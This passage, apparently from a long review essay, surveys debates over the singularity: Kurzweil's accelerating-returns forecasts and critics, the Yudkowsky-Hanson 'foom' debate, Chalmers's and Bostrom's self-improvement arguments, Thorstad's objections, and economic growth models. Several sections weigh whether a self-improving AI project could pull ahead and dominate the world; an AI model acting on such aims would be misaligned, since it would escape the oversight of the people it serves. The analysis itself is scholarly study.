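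Kurzweil more or less agreed in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), calling Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and saying the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past. Forecasting requires a chart with an ordinary time axis and some reason to expect the trend to continue. He also agreed with Kelly that the singularity was not a single event, and said he had in mind a black hole's event horizon, beyond which it is hard to see.

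This is a large concession because, without the milestones, Kurzweil's forecast depends on computing and similar technologies, where the data are much better but the link to general progress is looser. Kelly was right that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, but a hyperbolic curve does not, so he went too far in calling the singularity meaningless.

### S-curves and missing milestones

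Although Modis had helped supply the milestones, he became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, his review of the 2005 book, he accused Kurzweil of neglecting to check data and estimate uncertainties. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued on mathematical grounds that natural growth follows an S-curve and never stays exponential, and that people mistake the early part of the curve for an exponential.

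Modis tried to work out how much growth remains at the point where people get excited. If a process has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, an exponential that matches its early growth is too high by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the error is about 15 per cent, which Modis thought most people would notice. He also argued that a process with less than about a tenth of its growth behind it can't yet have much effect on society. For American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip, and world population, what Kurzweil called the "knee" of the curve came at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling. That leaves at most about a fourteenfold increase, far too little for a singularity.

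A curve that still looks exponential could be at 10 per cent of its ceiling or at a millionth of one per cent, so the data give only a minimum for the growth that remains. Modis got his maximum from the seedling argument, but computers had already changed society a great deal by 2012 without being anywhere near a tenth of the way to their limits.

Modis's forecasts show how hard it is to predict where an S-curve will level off. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise by a factor of less than eight before it levelled off. Intel's leading server chip of 2012 had about three billion. In 2023 Apple began selling a laptop chip with 92 billion, about 30 times as many, though that chip includes a large graphics processor. Modis also expected that internet use would not rise much above 67 per cent of people in the European Union, and would level off at 33 per cent in the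 world outside the United States and the EU. By 2024, according to the International Telecommunication Union, about nine in ten Europeans and two thirds of the world's population were online. Internet use does follow an S-curve, since it can't pass 100 per cent, but the ceiling is much higher than Modis predicted.

Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but said that a new one takes over from the old. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, replied that there are slow periods between successive S-curves, and that the small curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The larger curve may well level off eventually, but this raises the same question about how high the ceiling is.

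Modis used the milestones to test the exponential trend more directly. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he wrote that if they had kept arriving on an exponential schedule, three should have come in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none of these, and an S-curve put the next milestone around 2033.

This counts against Kurzweil's smooth acceleration, but it depends on what Modis counted as a milestone. Smartphones spread after 2007, and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, took off in 2012. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) used a different list, with 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. He treated AI as a new milestone about as important as the internet, and expected the next around 2050. By that list, a milestone had arrived years before 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still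 concludes that the pace of change may soon begin to slow.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, counted many more events. In a 2005 paper he took more than 7,000 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. By 2005 it was about seven innovations a year for every billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. American patents per person peaked in 1915.

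Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary, which is fair, though his critics said the same about his milestones. Dividing by population can also hide growth in total innovation. Seven innovations a year per billion people comes to about 45 a year for the world of 2005, but only about four for the much smaller population of 1600. The total could therefore have increased more than tenfold while the rate per person stood still. Huebner's figures are better evidence of diminishing returns, which Kurzweil's equation leaves out, than of a coming end to progress.

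### The complexity brake

In "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article for MIT's *Technology Review* in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that hardware might continue to improve but doubted that software would. In their view, people could not write a program with human-level intelligence without first understanding how human intelligence works, and progress in that understanding isn't exponential. The deeper researchers study a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more elaborate their theories must become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. A computer has billions of nearly identical transistors, but evolution shaped each part of the brain for its own purposes, so understanding one part may not help much with the next.

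Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. He argued that the brain can't contain billions of separately designed parts because the genome is too small to describe them. After compression, the genome holds about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM computer that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson had gathered much of its knowledge by reading millions of pages, without anyone programming each fact by hand.

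The genome argument shows that the instructions for building a brain are short, but short instructions can still be extremely hard to understand. The 50 million bytes also leave out the living cell in which the genome works, the body, and the world in which that body grows up. Allen and Greaves could accept Kurzweil's numbers and still expect neuroscience to take a century.

The point about Watson has held up better. Later language models learned to write, translate and program from huge amounts of text, and their developers did not first have to work out how people do these things. Allen and Greaves were wrong to assume that machine intelligence required a theory of human intelligence. But the brake could still apply, since AI research could itself grow more complex.

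### The comparison with religion

Some critics thought the singularity's appeal had little to do with data. The philosopher John Gray compared it to apocalyptic myths in which a single event interrupts history and transforms the world. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote in 2010 that engineers were creating a new religion. Kelly compared it to the Rapture, when some Christians believe Jesus will take the faithful to heaven without their dying.

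Kurzweil called the last stage of his history "The Universe Wakes Up", and an earlier book, which he wrote with a doctor, had the subtitle *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

A resemblance like this proves little by itself. The more serious charge is that people badly want not to die and want history to be going somewhere, so an idea that promises both will attract believers whether or not it is true. Their number and confidence are therefore very weak evidence for it. They will also tend to choose evidence that fits, explain away evidence that doesn't, and see each new gadget as a sign. Lanier added the moral objection that if people regard machines as higher beings, they stop noticing the human work inside them, and engineers can avoid responsibility for what they build.

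This charge is a good reason to distrust some of the evidence. Motives can easily affect a list of history's most important events, but they have much less effect on the number of calculations a thousand dollars buys, which anyone can check. The charge can't show that the singularity won't happen, though. People have hoped for cures for terrible diseases with something like religious fervour, and some of the cures worked. The charge also doesn't fit everyone who has made the argument. I. J. Good thought that the first machines in an intelligence explosion might exterminate humanity, which is not a comforting belief, although religions also predict apocalypses.

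### After large language models

In June 2024 Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He kept the law of accelerating returns, his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and the forecast that people will merge with their machines. His account of how AI would reach human level changed most. In 2005 he had expected much of the software to come from scanning the brain and copying how it works. By 2024 he could point to neural networks that had learned from text. He also gave more space to falling poverty and rising literacy as evidence that technology improves ordinary life. That may be true, but these trends do little to show that progress is accelerating towards a singularity.

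Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was one of Kurzweil's best-known sceptics. He once compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could separate the two. In June 2022 he still argued in *The Economist* that the language model GPT-3 had no idea what it was saying. A year later he told an interviewer that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing, and that AI might soon leave humans far behind.

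Hofstadter's change of mind carries some weight because he plainly did not want to reach that conclusion. But it concerned what machines could do, not Kurzweil's curves. It was also incomplete, since in July 2023 he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

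## 2000 to 2024: Philosophers and forecasters test the self-improvement argument

Kurzweil and his critics argued mostly about historical data. Other writers examined a premise that I. J. Good had left unstated, that each improvement in a machine makes the next one at least as easy as the last. Historical data could not test this directly, because no machine had yet designed a better successor on its own. These writers therefore tried to work out what the premise required and what evidence might support or weaken it.

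### Seed AI and the return on thinking

In 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, helped found the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He hoped to bring about the singularity as quickly as possible by building a "seed AI", a program that would start small and improve itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a seed AI, unlike ordinary machine learning, gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. A chess program that learns from its games gets better at chess but not at writing chess programs.

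LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference page on a forum that Yudkowsky founded, adds that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks and other systems designed for different purposes. That guess looks wrong so far, because the AI systems that now help write code for their successors are neural networks, though human engineers still run the process.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much extra thinking an AI could do if it spent some of its thinking on getting more computing power or finding better algorithms. He also asked whether reinvesting that extra thinking would produce an equally large gain.

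He returned to the chain reaction of his 2007 essay, this time with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. In Fermi's pile each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. But about six neutrons in a thousand are released late, when fragments of the split atoms break down. Counting only the immediate neutrons, each led to just 0.9946 new ones, so without the delayed neutrons the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

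An AI's investments in itself would also pay off at different speeds. A new chip factory takes years, but an AI might rewrite its own software or buy time on existing computers within days. In Yudkowsky's explosive case, the quick gains are enough to keep the process growing, so the AI becomes far more capable before anyone has built a factory. (He stressed that he was not arguing from the analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent.)

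He also described two slower cases. In the "fizzle", returns grow only as the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it. In the "combustion", a view he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, each AI contributes at most a tiny part of total progress. AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, until it takes between a month and a year to double in size.

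Yudkowsky based part of his case for an intelligence explosion on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder. He admitted that this was incredibly oversimplified. The comparison also doesn't measure self-improvement, because natural selection improved early humans' brains and they did not use their growing intelligence to redesign them.

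His better argument starts from the same fact. Farming, science and computers all brought people large gains, but nobody could use those gains to get faster neurons or a larger brain. An AI could use its gains to improve its equivalents of both. Human economic growth may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the thinker itself improves. This is a good reason to be less certain about the future, but it doesn't show that each improvement would lead to enough further improvement to cause an explosion.

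### One project or the whole world

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden take-off. They disagreed most about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve one another and keeps the improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.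 Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. He also listed conditions that keep a leader from getting too far ahead. Rivals may learn what the leader is doing, share its technical standards, or profit from its success by selling it things it needs. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative, but the farming and industrial revolutions were much less lopsided, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaks.

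Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post in the debate, Yudkowsky explained recursion using the example of a bond. If a man buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year, his income from it never grows, and his total earnings rise by the same amount every year. If he used the interest to buy more bonds at the same rate, his income would keep rising, reaching about $814 a year after ten years. The amount he already had would then determine how quickly he got more, which Yudkowsky wrote as dy/dt = F(y).

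That equation also allows self-improvement to stall. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the computer, can translate itself into a faster version. The faster version produces the same translation, so a second round gains nothing. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky had claimed that a process applied to itself should either flatline or take off, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace. In the comments on the later post, he agreed that most AIs would not take off. Hanson replied that it was then an open question which ones would. Hanson was right, because the outcome depends on F, and Yudkowsky had not established what F would be for an AI.

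Yudkowsky's most vivid example of a sudden lead was that of humans over chimpanzees. He wrote in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that the two share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet their brains are effectively in different classes. He guessed that one improvement led to another, as when the skill of modelling other animals' minds helped our ancestors to model their own. The example also fits Hanson's explanation, because chimpanzees had no way to copy a human brain or rent the use of one. AI companies, by contrast, can hire their rivals' staff, read published research and pay for access to a competitor's system.

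The limited record since then favours Hanson. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and rivals had comparable models within about a year. But none of those models did most of the work of designing its successor, so Yudkowsky's case remains untested. A year's lead would matter far more if models improved a hundredfold in that time than if they improved modestly.

### Chalmers's premises

In 2010 Chalmers set out the argument so that opponents would have to say which step they rejected. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence.

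1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

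Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate one on a computer. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks how hard it is to produce must live where it did evolve, so its existence on Earth may be weak evidence of the difficulty. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers decided to rely mainly on the brain emulation argument.

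The second premise requires an extendible method, meaning a way of creating intelligence that people can improve to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot produce a genius just by improving the process. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. But programmers can usually improve a learning program by giving it a better algorithm or more training. Chalmers thought emulated brains would at least help researchers find an extendible method.

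The third premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gain instead halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

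Chalmers showed that the argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. It needs an ability that improves itself, such as skill at programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The link could fail, since systems might keep getting better at programming without getting much better at science or at making peace.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people might choose not to build self-improving systems, or that the systems might choose not to build successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent the development of such systems, since a foreign power might then build them first.

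Chalmers gave much less support for the proportionality thesis than for the rest of his argument. He wrote that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person determined whether they designed a computer or nothing of importance. In 2012 he replied to 26 commentaries on his article and regretted that none had concentrated on the thesis. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close to addressing it when he objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions required each improvement to be of at least a certain size. This met the logical objection but left open whether real machines could keep making improvements that large.

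At one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, a teacher suggested a parody of the self-improvement argument. Suppose people train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that human brains may set a limit. The same might be true of machines that design machines.

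As a fallback, Chalmers argued that even if AI systems stopped getting smarter, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, a speed-up of about 158 million times. But the Manhattan Project also had to wait for factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster physicists could not have removed all of that delay.

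### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reduced the problem to a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes optimization power as the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance as the effort required to add one more unit of intelligence. If designers supply 100 units of effort a month and each point of improvement requires 50, the system gains two points a month. If their effort doubles but the effort required per point triples, it gains only 1.33 points a month.

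The same race can continue over many generations. Suppose each generation of AI is 10 per cent more capable than the last and does design work 10 per cent faster, and the first new generation takes a month. A hundredfold gain in capability takes 49 generations, and the total time depends on how much more work each generation takes than the one before.

| Extra work for each generation | Time for a hundredfold gain |
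|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 months |
| 10% | about 4 years |
| 15% | about 14 years |
| 30% | about 1,600 years |

The generations get shorter only in the first row. With 15 per cent more work each time, progress slows throughout, but the hundredfold gain still arrives within Chalmers's "decades". With 30 per cent more, there is no explosion in any useful sense.

In his own, more dramatic model, Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so a system twice as intelligent takes half the effort to improve by another point. If the system's contribution to its own design also doubles, improvement becomes four times as fast. His example starts with outside designers whose efforts alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Once the system's own effort matches theirs, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the modeled intelligence goes to infinity after 18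 months.

He used Moore's law to justify the falling recalcitrance. If roughly constant effort kept doubling the capacity of computers, each added unit of capacity must have taken less effort over time. Thorstad found two mistakes in this argument. First, effort was not constant, because by one estimate it took 18 times as much research to sustain Moore's law in 2014 as in 1971. Second, transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that the intelligence of computers had grown by that much.

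The first mistake matters less than it appears to. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors rose about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014. Even with 18 times the effort, each additional transistor took less than a hundred-thousandth of the research it took in 1971. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen steeply, much as Bostrom assumed. But if each doubling of transistors adds a fixed step of intelligence, each step took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. The dispute therefore depends on Thorstad's second point.

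### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, granted that machines might reach human-level intelligence. He doubted that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond ours, so impressive new AI systems are not enough to refute him.

Thorstad first argued that the claim needs strong evidence because long periods of accelerating growth are rare. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion, he added, since intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. But that pace would easily satisfy Chalmers, who allowed decades. The objection is much stronger against Bostrom, who thought the take-off would probably take between minutes and a few years.

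Thorstad also relied on diminishing returns to research, arguing that replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining discoveries easier. This is true, but in an intelligence explosion the researchers also become more skilled and more numerous. Some of the models Thorstad cites allow runaway growth despite diminishing returns. His objection defeats the argument only if the difficulty of research rises faster than the researchers' ability. Otherwise, diminishing returns slow the process, as in the table.

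Thorstad concluded that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. His arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. It rules out growth that keeps accelerating, but not a tenfold speedup, which would pack a decade of progress into a year. Ord later argued that a runaway to infinity needs generation times close to zero. This helps Thorstad's case, because any step with a fixed minimum time keeps generation times from getting that short.

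One reply is that intelligent designers look for ways round a bottleneck. Yudkowsky had pointed out that an AI might try to remove whatever was slowing its progress, unlike uranium bricks, which do not try to push out the rod that slows their reaction. In 2025 Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought similarly argued that AI researchers who ran short of computing power could turn to methods that need less of it. Such workarounds may overcome some obstacles but not necessarily all of them, particularly when an experiment takes a long time to run.

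Thorstad's fourth objection concerns physical limits. Engineers already make transistors about ten times as wide as an atom, dense circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These obstacles are serious for an intelligence explosion that depends on ever better chips, but less so for one that begins with software. They also don't show that the limit on machine intelligence is near the human level. Chalmers had already counted resource shortages among his defeaters, so he could accept much of this objection and keep his conclusion. But a conclusion that holds only when resources are plentiful is less interesting.

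The final objection is that large increases in computing power produce only small increases in intelligence. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponentially more computing power produced only linear gains in performance. This result depends partly on the choice of scale. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points higher should score about a hundred times as much. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in relative scores. Chalmers had warned that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it.

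The self-improvement argument depends on how much useful design work the extra computing power produces, which no rating scale measures directly. Chalmers's fallback is useful here because doubling the computing power may make one AI system only slightly smarter, but it can run twice as many copies. Duplicated work and slow experiments would still hold back their research, so twice as many copies might not make twice the progress. But Thorstad's evidence about the performance of single systems does not settle how much a growing population of them could do.

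Thorstad was more successful against the positive arguments. He pointed out that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that returns would stay high through dozens of generations. He also argued that Chalmers had confused intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Bostrom had suggested other reasons why recalcitrance might be low. For instance, a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, or a system might learn a great deal by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad replied that the single insight was only a hope, and that absorbing the library would improve a system without making it superintelligent. Developers have since trained language models on trillions of words. The models improved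 far more than most people expected, but training on text alone did not set off an intelligence explosion.

More recent experiments also give sceptics some support. Zhang and two colleagues report that most attempts to have language models improve themselves without human help level off quickly. Having a model criticise and revise its own answers stops helping after a few rounds, and without outside feedback, models often make their reasoning worse. More elaborate systems rewrite the software around the model, but they still depend on tests that people design. The researchers suspect that a system must be able to model its own workings to sustain self-improvement, though they acknowledge that their mathematics does not prove this about current models.

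These results are evidence against the idea that a program could keep improving itself by thinking alone. They are weaker evidence against self-improvement at an AI company, where systems can test their ideas on real hardware and people can correct their mistakes. Such outside feedback takes time and money, so relying on it could greatly slow self-improvement without stopping it.

A slower process would also weaken Bostrom's case that a single project could dominate the world. As Thorstad notes, Bostrom accepted that a slow take-off would give competitors more time to catch up. If the take-off lasted decades, they would have many chances to copy the leader, as Hanson had expected in 2008.

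## 1993 to 2024: Economists look for a singularity in growth data

Economists also looked for growth that feeds on itself, but in a much longer record, the history of population, research and output.

### A million years of growth

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave an economic explanation for the kind of population curve von Foerster had drawn. Inventing something costs the same however many people use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors. Kremer therefore assumed that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. Following Thomas Malthus, he also assumed that better technology increases the population rather than income per person. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

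The record from 1,000,000 BC to 1990 fits this fairly well. Population grew by about 0.0003 per cent a year at the start, 0.06 per cent around the time of Christ and 2 per cent in the 1960s. In Kremer's main estimate, the annual growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. Extrapolating from the 1990 population of 5.3 billion gives an infinite population in about 2026, which is also von Foerster's date.

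Kremer didn't expect this to happen. In his fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and richer people have fewer children.

He also found a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from the Old World. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered, and then Tasmania, where they lacked even the boomerang. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order at random was 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but four cases aren't many, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suitable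 for farming.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described much the same history as a series of eras, each with steady exponential growth until a rare innovation switched the economy to a much faster rate. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gave rounded figures in which the hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first switch and 60 times faster at the second.

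Hanson wrote that another jump of this size would make the world economy double every week to every month. His arithmetic is off, because dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. His shorter times fit his preferred model, in which industrial growth is still speeding up toward a doubling time of about six years. A simpler version of the model fits the data almost as well, and its estimates for the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years.

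His dates are just as uncertain. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the preferred model puts the next switch in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote. Using the number of doublings in animal brain size instead gives about 2075.

Kremer's equation goes to infinity at a definite date, while Hanson's never does, however many times the economy switches growth modes. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to his data. It went to infinity in 2004, and its average error was about 10 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for the growth modes. But the growth modes have more adjustable constants, so they should fit better even if they are wrong.

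The early data are too sparse to settle the matter. Kremer had three population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, all from one 1960 article. Hanson replaced them with two based partly on genetics. Kremer's series starts with 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC, while Hanson's has 500,000 in 750,000 BC. Kremer's doesn't reach that level for several hundred thousand years.

Hanson's figures for early output also come largely from population. As Hanson (2000) explains, the economic historian Brad De Long calculated output per person from population growth, using a relation that held roughly between 1850 and 1950. The two studies therefore rely on nearly the same evidence.

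Kremer answered doubts about the early figures by arguing that prehistoric growth must have been tiny, whatever the exact numbers. This shows that growth sped up over the long run, but not whether it did so smoothly or in steps.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Kremer's simple version has trouble with the twentieth century. Charles Jones, another economist, pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, yet growth had not sped up. He proposed a different equation for the growth of ideas:

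dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating one another's work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only about 41 per cent.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, 1 − β corresponds to r in dA/dt = kA^r, so growth is exponential if β is 0 and slower if β is above 0. When β is above 0, keeping growth exponential takes more and more researchers. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 2, research labour has to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 2 per cent a year.

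Ord notes that the ever-growing supply of researchers in Jones's model comes from population growth, which better technology had made possible. If population levels off and the share of people doing research stops rising, growth fades. Runaway growth would need some other way of turning better technology into more research labour, such as machines that do research.

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For computer chips, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The density of transistors kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, but this took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, the figure Thorstad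 used against Bostrom. Research productivity therefore fell by almost 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

Even so, chips are a favourable case for runaway improvement. Density doubled more than 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. In Solomonoff's model, the number of machine researchers doubles with each doubling, which would have been more than enough to supply the extra effort.

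Bloom and his co-authors calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily. If income grows at 2 per cent a year, it doubles in about 35 years, and research effort would have to rise more than sixfold in that time.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude that in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, a one per cent rise in the level of technology speeds up further progress by well under one per cent if the number of researchers stays the same. That is too little for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

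In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than exponentially. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent after fifty years, when productivity reaches 200.

### The task that nobody can automate

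In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled what would happen if machines took over more and more tasks. If machines did every task needed to produce goods, including more machines, growth would no longer depend on the supply of workers. If each machine makes enough in a year to build a tenth of another, the number of machines grows by 10 per cent a year. If better technology raises that tenth to a fifth, the number grows by 20 per cent a year. Growth therefore speeds up as technology improves. If machines also do the research that improves the technology, output in some versions of the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

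One essential task that doesn't get faster can prevent this. Imagine an engineering firm with 100 workers. Every bridge needs one design and one safety inspection, each of which takes one worker a year at first. New software then doubles the speed of design every year, but inspection never gets faster. The firm keeps moving workers from design to inspection so that nobody is idle.

| Year | Designs per designer | Designers | Inspectors | Finished bridges |
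|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Output grows by about a third in the first year, a fifth in the second and a ninth in the third. After ten years design is a thousand times faster, but the firm builds only twice as many bridges, and nearly all its wages go to inspectors. The economist William Baumol described the same pattern across whole economies in the 1960s. Industries whose productivity rises quickly become cheaper and take up less of people's spending, so the slower industries increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

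This helps explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. It also suggests that automating the final task could matter more than automating all the others. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) gives the example of aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles the flights per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots.

The bridge firm couldn't get around its bottleneck because extra design work couldn't replace an inspection. Real firms can often substitute one input for another, up to a point, and economists measure how easily they can do this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, the cheap input can gradually replace the scarce one, but if it is below one, the scarce input limits total output.

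### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, began by examining 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 to see whether people spent a growing share of their money on the things whose prices fell fastest. They generally spent a slightly smaller share on those things, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

He then built a model in which machines and software can replace workers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, and become 10 per cent more effective every year. Growth seems to change little for decades, but becomes extremely high after about 70 years. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the pace of innovation never changes.

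Nordhaus derived six signs from the model to look for in American data. Most of the data series ended between 2012 and 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* gives later results, keeping three of his signs and adding others. The table shows its ratings as of July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
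| 1. Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous, since the elasticity is close to one | Dropped as too hard to track |
| 2. Productivity growth speeds up | Negative, since it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| 3. Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Positive | Strong evidence |
| 4. The capital stock rises ever faster relative to output | Negative, since the ratio fell slowly | Dropped because it could move either way |
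| 5. Computers, software and similar assets make up a rising share of capital | Positive | Strong evidence on one measure, mild on two |
| 6. Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped as too hard to track |

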